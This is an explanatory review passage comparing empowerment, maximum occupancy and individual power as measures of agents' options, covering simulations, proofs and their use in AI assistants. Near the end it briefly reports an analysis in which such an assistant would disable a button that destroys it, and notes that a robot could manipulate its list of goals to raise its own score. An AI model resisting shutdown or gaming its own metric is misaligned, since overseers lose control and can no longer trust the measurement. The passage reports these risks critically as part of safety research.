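The empowerment agent started in the middle of a room with 30 units of energy. At each step it calculated the five-step empowerment of every state it could enter next, then moved to the one where it was highest, breaking ties at random. The researchers chose five steps so that the agent could take other rooms into account without making the calculation too slow. The empowerment agent went back and forth between the middle of the room and the food. The occupancy agent, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.99, visited all four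 rooms.

The other world was the cart and pole, this time without noise. The agent could push the cart with a large or small force in either direction, or not at all. The empowerment agent considered sequences of three pushes, each lasting ten time steps of 0.02 seconds. It kept the pole near upright with constant small corrections, much like an agent rewarded only for staying alive. It behaved randomly only because of errors in estimating empowerment, so a better estimate would have made it more predictable. The occupancy agent, with γ = 0.98, swung the pole from side to side and moved the cart over much of the track.

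An earlier workshop paper by Moreno-Bote and Ramirez-Ruiz (2023), *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared*, described the same contrast in a grid world and a cart-pole. Moreno-Bote, who helped propose the occupancy principle, co-wrote both papers.

These results support the occupancy principle as an account of why animals behave variably, and they count against empowerment as a complete account of behaviour. They provide little evidence about which measure counts options better, because the researchers judged the agents by how varied their behaviour was, which is close to what the occupancy agent maximises. Keeping the pole upright may well leave the most options open, even if an agent that does so never uses them.

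### The agents also planned differently

The two agents differed in more than their objectives.

| | Occupancy agent | Empowerment agent |
|---|---|---|
| How far it looked ahead in the grid | About 100 steps, with gradual discounting | 5 steps after the next move |
| How far it looked ahead with the cart | About 1 second, with gradual discounting | 0.6 seconds after the next move |
| How it chose an action | At random, favouring actions with higher value | Always the highest-scoring next state |
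| Moves into a wall in the grid | Not available | Available, but with no effect |

The first two figures for the occupancy agent were calculated with the usual rule of thumb for a horizon, 1/(1 − γ) steps. By that rule, the horizons differed greatly in the grid but were fairly similar for the cart, so a short horizon is a better explanation for the agent staying in one room than for the pole staying steady.

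The last row matters because an occupancy agent that loses moves beside a wall has a reason to avoid walls. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues found that this agent behaved differently when they gave it nine actions in every living state. They expected removing the useless moves to make little difference to the empowerment agent, which gains nothing from them.

The paper contains some evidence that the occupancy agent needed to plan ahead, as well as vary its actions, to visit every room. As γ approaches zero, an occupancy agent with β = 0 chooses each available action with equal probability, which makes it a random walker. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested a random walker in the four rooms, and it died before it had explored much of the arena.

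Planning further ahead would probably not have made the empowerment agent tour the rooms. The four rooms are mirror images, so every position has a counterpart with the same score in each of the other three. An agent that added up empowerment over a long future would gain nothing by moving to a counterpart, and it would usually lose some on the way. The scores also depend only on the state, so they work like ordinary rewards, which can always be maximised in a known world by a fixed rule with no randomness. A better planner might change where the agent settled, but it would not give the agent a reason to vary its behaviour.

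The experiment with hidden food is harder to interpret. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote think their empowerment agent stuck to one food source partly because its horizon was only five steps. The other source was eight moves away, so the agent could not take it into account. They didn't test a ten-step horizon because it would have taken too much computation.

### Why empowerment does not add up

As the lift ride showed, mutual information, unlike path entropy, isn't always the sum of its steps. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove this by comparing a two-step path with its separate steps. Most of the terms in their proof cancel, and the remainder can be written as

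I(whole path) − I(step 1) − I(step 2) = I(A2; S1 | A1),

where A1 and A2 are the actions and S1 is the state between them, all from a given starting state. The right-hand side is what the second action reveals about the state in which the agent took it, beyond what the first action already showed. For the lift passenger who chose L or B according to the floor, this is the 1 bit that the separate steps missed.

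In a deterministic world the gap is zero, because the first action determines S1. The agents' actions in the four rooms and on the cart had deterministic outcomes, so this proof doesn't explain why the empowerment agent couldn't plan recursively there.

The obstacle in the four rooms was that ordinary empowerment counts endpoints. On the open grid, many two-step routes end in the same cells. Computing the two-step score requires knowing which cells each neighbour can reach, because the neighbours' scores alone don't show the overlap.

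The direct method is to try every sequence of actions. With nine moves, there are 59,049 five-step sequences from each starting state, and about 3.5 billion ten-step sequences. For the occupancy agent, each round of calculation considers every action once in each state, which is at most about 95,000 cases for the whole arena. Looking further ahead requires more rounds, but each round takes the same amount of computation. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote needed about 250 rounds with γ = 0.99.

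This is a practical advantage for occupancy, but the comparison overstates it. When moves are deterministic, a program can merge routes as soon as they reach the same state, so the amount of computation depends on the number of states instead of the number of sequences. Merging is harder when food appears and disappears at random, as in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's world, because two routes to the same cell can give different chances of having eaten. The closed-loop version of empowerment based on directed information adds up over steps, even with noise.

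Additivity also doesn't affect whether an agent can plan to have high empowerment later. Once a program has calculated the empowerment of every state, it can add up those values along a path like any other reward.

### Separating the objective from the planner

An experiment in the four rooms could use this fact. Researchers would first calculate five-step empowerment for all 10,504 states, then test four agents, pairing each objective with both a five-step horizon and a long discounted future. All four would choose from the same actions using the same partly random rule. The researchers would adjust the randomness so that the agents lived about equally long, then record how many rooms each one visited and its empowerment along the way.

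If the far-sighted empowerment agent visited all four rooms, the original contrast would be mostly due to planning. If it stayed in one room while an equally random occupancy agent visited all four, the contrast would be due to the objective. The argument from mirror images implies that it would stay in one room, although the added randomness might sometimes move it through an opening.

Mylonas and Moreno-Bote have already run much of this test for another rival theory, active inference. In that theory, agents choose actions that keep them in preferred states and make their observations informative. Earlier versions searched a tree of possible futures, which takes exponentially more computation as the tree gets deeper. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote rewrote the objective so that both agents could plan by the same recursive method with γ = 0.99. A parameter set how strictly the active inference agent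 kept to its best action.

At the setting where the two agents' choices were about equally random and their lifespans were comparable, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, while the active inference agent made 3.8. The occupancy agent spent 26% of its time on a food source, compared with 41% for the active inference agent. Since the agents planned in the same way, the difference comes from their objectives.

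This is better evidence for the occupancy principle than the contrast with empowerment, but it also depends on the penalty for dying that the modellers chose. They set it at 100 for the active inference agent, although the preferences they had given the agent implied about 1,382. The agent lived much longer with the higher penalty, but its behaviour became nearly deterministic. With no penalty, it could prefer to starve.

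### Two entropies and one pole

Wissner-Gross and Freer's causal entropic force also brings a pole upright and keeps it there. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues group it with empowerment because both tend to hold an agent near certain states without producing diverse behaviour. But causal path entropy and occupancy are both entropies of future paths, so the type of formula can't explain why the pole stays steady under one and swings under the other.

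Causal path entropy scores a state by the undirected paths that start there, but the system need not follow any of them once the force has pushed it there. A caretaker who moved to whichever room offered the most varied random walks would wait in the hallway, just like the empowerment agent. An occupancy agent is scored on the paths it actually takes, so it would earn nothing by standing still.

The simulated carts also had different tasks. Wissner-Gross and Freer's pole could hang or swing freely, and the force had to lift it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' agent died if the pole tipped too far, so it could keep varying the angle only within a narrow range. Running both measures on the same cart under the same rules would remove that difference.

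Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe causal entropic forces as depending only on the entropy of the final state. On that description, the measure resembles empowerment for a further reason. When the agent's random pushes are the only source of uncertainty, this entropy equals the mutual information between actions and final state for one particular way of choosing actions. Empowerment is the maximum of that mutual information over all ways of choosing them. Both measures would favour an upright pole because small pushes there lead to widely different results. This explanation doesn't apply to the published formula, which covers whole paths and is open to Kappen's objection.

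A state's score depends on the options an agent would have there, so a state near upright can score highly even if the agent can't reach it. When Klyubin and colleagues mapped ten-step empowerment for a cart that could only be pushed left or right with a force of 10 newtons, the highest scores were for states slightly off centre. The agent could never reach these states by its own actions, although an experimenter could place it there. The researchers compare these states to "Garden of Eden" states, which have no predecessors.

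### Kiefer's hidden constraint

Kiefer argues that these theories have more in common than the comparisons suggest, because all of them maximise entropy under a constraint. Empowerment maximises the variety of outcomes while requiring that the agent's actions control them. Equivalently, it maximises the variety of actions while requiring that each action can be identified from its outcome. Active inference keeps future states as varied as possible while requiring that they fit what the agent expects from its model of itself and its surroundings, such as a normal body temperature.

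Occupancy seems to be an exception, since its formula rewards only entropy. Kiefer answers that the constraint lies in how the modeller divides the world into actions and states, as the lift's dead buttons illustrated. The simulations treat death as the end of all variety. In a physically realistic model, death would break down the boundary between the agent and its surroundings, and the remains would drift towards thermal equilibrium, a high-entropy state. Death therefore "ought to be *attractive*" to an occupancy agent unless something already distinguishes the agent from its environment.

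Mylonas and Moreno-Bote largely accept this reading. They say both theories combine a pressure to explore with a pressure to survive, which is explicit in active inference and implicit in occupancy. Kiefer also cites work in which empowerment agents show similar task-directed behaviour when their world contains absorbing states. This weakens any claim that purposeful-looking behaviour is special evidence for occupancy. But it doesn't account for the difference in variety, because agents whose objectives share a general form can still behave very differently, as the caretakers do.

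The argument about death depends on the weights. In the four rooms, a living agent earns at most ln 9, or 2.20, per step from its choice of moves. Suppose a modeller let a dead agent's remains change at random at every step, among ten equally likely arrangements. With equal weights on actions and transitions, the dead agent would earn ln 10, or 2.30, per step, so death would be worth more than any life at every discount factor. With β = 0, as in most of the experiments, the random changes would earn nothing, and death would be worth zero as long as a dead agent had only one action.

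## Should options that serve no goal count?

Noise raises neither empowerment nor average optimal value, but the two measures can still rank two positions differently. One example uses the panel of four unreliable levers and a panel of sixteen. On the first panel, each lever produces its intended outcome with probability 0.7 and each of the other three outcomes with probability 0.1. On the second, these probabilities are 0.4 for the intended outcome and 0.04 for each of the other fifteen. Rewards are independent and uniform, as before.

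| Panel | Empowerment, in bits | Average best value |
|---|---|---|
| Four levers | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Sixteen levers | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The order reverses because the extra outcomes don't improve the best reward enough to make up for the lost reliability. Pulling one of the four levers is like getting the intended outcome with probability 0.6 and otherwise drawing any of the four outcomes at random. With sixteen levers, the probability of getting the intended outcome by control rather than chance is only 0.36. The best of four rewards averages 0.80, which is 0.30 more than a random outcome, so control adds 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 to the average reward. The best of sixteen averages 0.94, so control adds 0.36 × 0.44 = 0.16. Measured in bits, the extra outcomes do make up for the lost reliability, because sixteen reliable levers would score twice as much as four.

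This result depends on the uniform distribution, which caps rewards at 1. With exponentially distributed rewards of mean 1, the sixteen levers score 1.86 and the four score 1.65, so average best value agrees with empowerment. The two measures differ in how they weigh a wide choice against a reliable one. Every outcome on both panels is worth something to somebody, and a harder test of empowerment is a case where most outcomes matter to nobody.

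### Power as the ability to attain goals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues examine that case by comparing empowerment with a measure that starts from a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, proposed the measure and called it individual power. Suppose a person might have any one of N goals. Their capability for a goal g, written C(g), is the probability that they would attain it if they pursued it, with an optional discount for delay. Individual power is

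I_h = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum is over all the goals on the list. A person who can attain any of k goals for certain, and none of the others, has log2 k bits of individual power.

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of conditions. For example, adding an unattainable goal to the list must change nothing, and the powers of two independent situations must add up. Power must also rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1. If each lever's outcome is a goal, the sixteen levers give more individual power than the four when ζ is below about 2.48, and less above that.

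Individual power also differs from average optimal value because capability depends on a model of how the person would really behave, so it can allow for mistakes and ignorance. Average optimal value assumes the person follows the best possible policy for each goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues link this measure to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. It is the information that the path of states carries about the person's goal:

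I(G; path) = H(G) − H(G | path).

G is the goal, and an observer considers all N goals equally likely before the path begins. Goal revelation is zero if the person behaves the same way whatever their goal is. It reaches its maximum, log2 N, if the observer can always work out the goal from the path.

### From attainment to empowerment

The main theorem puts these quantities in order:

B ≤ I(G; path) ≤ I(A → path) ≤ empowerment.

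B is a lower limit calculated from individual power, and it rises as individual power rises. I(A → path) is the directed information from the person's actual behaviour. Empowerment here is the closed-loop version over the whole path. The argument has four steps:

1. An observer watches the path and guesses that the person wanted whichever goal it satisfied. This requires that no path satisfies two goals. The guess is right at least as often as the person attains their goal, so the error rate is at most e = 1 − 2^I_h/N.
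2. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits how uncertain an observer with this error rate can be. At most h(e) + e log2(N − 1) bits of uncertainty remain. Subtracting this from log2 N gives B, which is set to zero if e is no better than the error rate of blind guessing.
3. The goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The path therefore can't reveal more about the goal than the directed information from the actions to the path.
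4. Empowerment is the largest directed information over all ways of behaving, and the person's actual behaviour is one of them.

For the four unreliable levers with ζ = 1, the error rate is 0.3 and B = 2 − (0.881 + 0.475) = 0.64 bits. This equals the panel's empowerment, so all four quantities are equal. They are also equal for the sixteen levers, because on both panels the errors are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes. In less regular situations, the four are not all equal.

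Individual power itself is not part of the chain. It is 1.49 bits for the four levers, more than twice their empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never below empowerment in a single choice where each outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is fully rational.

The theorem means that a person who can attain many goals must have influence over what happens. The reverse doesn't follow.

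### A board of switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with an example in which a person stands in a hub next to four rooms and a board of seven switches. The person wants to enter one particular room and has three moves. A robot can either enable the switches and keep the rooms shut, or open the rooms and disable the switches.

When the switches work, each move has eight distinguishable results, since the person can flip any of the seven switches or wait. Three moves give 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. When the rooms are open, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three moves, or never enter one, which gives 13 paths, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment therefore shuts them out of every room they might want to enter.

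| Measure | Switches work | Rooms open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over the whole path | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Empowerment over the final state | 6 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Directed information from actual behaviour | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows that the problem arises even without counting whole paths. In three moves the person can leave the board in 64 patterns, but with the rooms open they can end up in only five places. More switches or moves widen the gap without limit. A person with four possible goals needs only 2 bits of influence to pursue them, but empowerment counts any influence beyond that in full.

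The third row shows the effective empowerment of someone who pursues their goal. They keep trying to enter a shut room, and because this has no effect, their actions generate no information. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would open the rooms. It would lose this advantage if the person idly played with the switches, because each flip would count as influence.

### Swapped buttons

Goal revelation gives the right answer for the switch board but fails in another way. One example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues can be pictured as a drinks machine with one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees a drink knows what the customer wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

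Suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea. Customers still press the button for the drink they want. None of them gets the right drink, so each customer's capability falls from 0.9 to 0, and B falls from 0.531 bits to 0. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can work out what customers wanted from what they got. The same is true of any rearrangement in which every goal leads to the wrong outcome. Goal revelation depends on how distinct the outcomes are rather than which goal each one follows.

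The swap doesn't change empowerment either, nor does it change average optimal value, because the best policy is to press the other button. Both measures correctly reflect that the machine still offers both drinks. Individual power falls to its lowest possible value because it is calculated as if customers don't know about the swap. That assumption is reasonable for a first visit but poor for a regular customer. So the example is partly about what people know, whereas in the switch board example, knowing more wouldn't get the person into a room.

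Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had noticed the same problem with keyboards. If someone scrambles the keys, each key still produces its own letter, so the information between the keypress and the next state is unchanged. To fix this, they add the information between the current state and the user's command, assuming that people give more erratic commands when an interface confuses them. They tested the combined score on 540,000 examples of people typing, playing video games and controlling simulated robots. Its rank correlation with task success averaged 0.43.

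This is evidence that a score can distinguish good interfaces from bad ones without information about what people want. But this works only if people's confusion shows in their behaviour, because the score would not distinguish a customer who always confidently pressed the wrong button from a satisfied one.

### A thousand random environments

The switch board and the swapped buttons are designed to make the measures disagree. To see how often they disagree otherwise, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions that could lead to five outcomes, with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to produce the outcome they wanted. The researchers set ζ to 1.

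Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and B 0.274 bits. The theorem's order held in all 50,000 states. Individual power averaged 1.228 bits, which corresponds to roughly a 47% chance of attaining a goal. Noise accounted for most of what the paths did not reveal about the goal. In a third of the states, at least two goals also required the same action, so no observer could tell them apart.

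| Pair of measures | Mean rank correlation | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and B | 0.619 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and B | 0.581 | not given |

The rank correlation is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two measures put all the states in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. A value of 0.581 means the measures order about 79% of pairs of states the same way.

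The rank correlation of 0.581 also holds between empowerment and average optimal value when one outcome, chosen at random, has a reward of 1 and the others have none. This is because individual power always ranks states in the same order as B and, when ζ = 1, in the same order as this version of average optimal value.

Two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time, so the agreement that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe as close to a coin flip is well above chance. The disagreements were also usually small. The state with the highest B was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the most goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

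They caution that their set-up favours agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so the environments contained nothing like the useless switches, and nobody had swapped any outcomes. Adding such switches or swapping outcomes could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.863 with four actions and three outcomes, but 0.700 with twelve actions and eight outcomes. We therefore can't tell from the simulation how well the measures agree in a real house or office, where most of the things a person can change are irrelevant to what they want.

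### Which goals belong on the list?

A defender of empowerment can reply that the switches are useless only because Ruiz-Serra and colleagues left them off the list of goals. The switch board's average best value depends on what earns a reward. In the figures below, each possible final state has an independent, uniformly distributed reward.

| What the reward depends on | Switches work | Rooms open |
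|---|---|---|
| The person's location | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| The location and the pattern of switches together | 0.98 | 0.83 |

In the second row, every combination has its own reward, so the person would rather choose among 64 patterns than among five places. A reward distribution spread over all states therefore favors shutting the rooms, as empowerment does. In an intermediate case, the reward is a weighted average of one part for the location and one for the pattern, and the working switches score higher only if the pattern has more than about 41% of the weight.

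Individual power can lead to the same recommendation. Heitzig and Potham require every state to belong to at least one goal, but one broad goal, such as being in the hub whatever the switches show, could cover all the patterns. They worry, however, that a separate list of goals could be wrong or open to manipulation, for example if it split some goals into many more variations than others. One alternative they consider is to make every state a goal. Without discounting, the working switches would then score 6 bits and the open rooms 2.32 bits. This removes the need for a list, but the useless options count again.

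So part of the dispute is about which goals to include, and a modeller can't avoid that question by using empowerment. Leaving the switches out of the agent's sensors would solve the problem for empowerment too, but the modeller would have to decide that the switches don't matter. The practical difference is that a list of goals or rewards lets other people see and dispute this judgement.

One good reason to want a measure without goals is that people may not know their goals, may act against them or may change them, as Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. An assistant that acts on a wrong guess about those goals can do harm. Another reason is that someone may find a use for the switches next year.

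Myers and colleagues prove a result in favour of effective empowerment. For a sufficiently long horizon,

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × average reward,

where β measures how consistently the person chooses the better actions, e is about 2.718, and the average is over many possible reward functions. More effective empowerment therefore guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward. But the proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, so it covers a population of people to whom the switches matter as much as the rooms.

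Someone who refuses to assume any distribution of goals may have reason to prepare for the worst case. In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) study agents that learn skills by maximising mutual information before they know their task. They prove that these skills are not optimal for every reward function, but that they are the best starting point when an opponent picks the reward function to cause the most regret, provided the agent adapts to it in a certain way. Such an opponent might well reward a particular pattern of switches. A person's ordinary goals are less adversarial, so this is a weaker reason to count the switches when helping someone around the house.

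### An assistant that increases a person's options

The choice of measure matters when an AI system's task is to give a person more options. An assistant that maximises empowerment may give the person control over things they don't care about at the expense of things they do. An assistant that maximises goal revelation can't tell a working interface from one that always gives the wrong result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only measures of attainment can guarantee that people can still get what they want.

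An assistant can help someone without inferring their goals. Myers and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise a simulated cook's effective empowerment in the video game Overcooked. In three kitchens, the cook scored 72.0, 8.4 and 91.3 with this assistant; 59.4, 6.0 and 69.3 with one that acted at random; and 60.3, 6.0 and 39.2 with one that tried to infer the cook's rewards. The cook was already trying to make meals, so most of the cook's influence would have been over things that mattered for cooking.

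An empowerment maximiser would offer a person as many options as possible. Heitzig and Potham's assistant, which is based on individual power, would offer about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), because people make more mistakes with longer menus. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, it would offer 19 options, and the person would pick the one they wanted about 53% of the time. Raising ζ to 3 would halve the menu and raise the success rate to about 70%.

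The other example is an assistant that can ask for confirmation before carrying out an order. If the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and the discount factor is 0.99, asking once raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time would lower it slightly, because of the delay and the extra chances for error. An assistant that maximised empowerment would have no reason to ask, because empowerment is calculated as if the person used the channel perfectly.

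Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that none of the three quantities is a safe objective by itself. Individual power depends on a model of the person, which may be wrong, and on a list of goals, which a robot could manipulate to raise its own score. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, the assistant would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because people would then permanently lose its help. They call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

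Having more options can also conflict with what a person wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant should not try to prevent this. Counting only sensible goals doesn't solve the problem, because a measure that averages over possible goals can still fall when someone achieves their actual goal.

Increasing one person's options can also reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants reduced the bystander's effective empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions. In an office, for example, an assistant might keep its manager's calendar flexible by reserving all the meeting rooms.

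Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest a more modest use, monitoring how much power people keep once a system is deployed. This requires only two figures from the system's records, which are how often people attain the goal they pursue and how many of the N goals an average path satisfies, intentionally or not. Suppose people attain their goal 80% of the time and an average path satisfies two out of ten goals. A path would then satisfy a randomly chosen goal only 20% of the time, and the difference between 80% and 20% guarantees at least 1.2 bits of goal revelation. A positive score is a good sign only if the success rate is above the chance rate, because a system that always thwarted people would also get a positive score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training the system on this figure, because rewarding a system for its own measurement makes the measurement unreliable.
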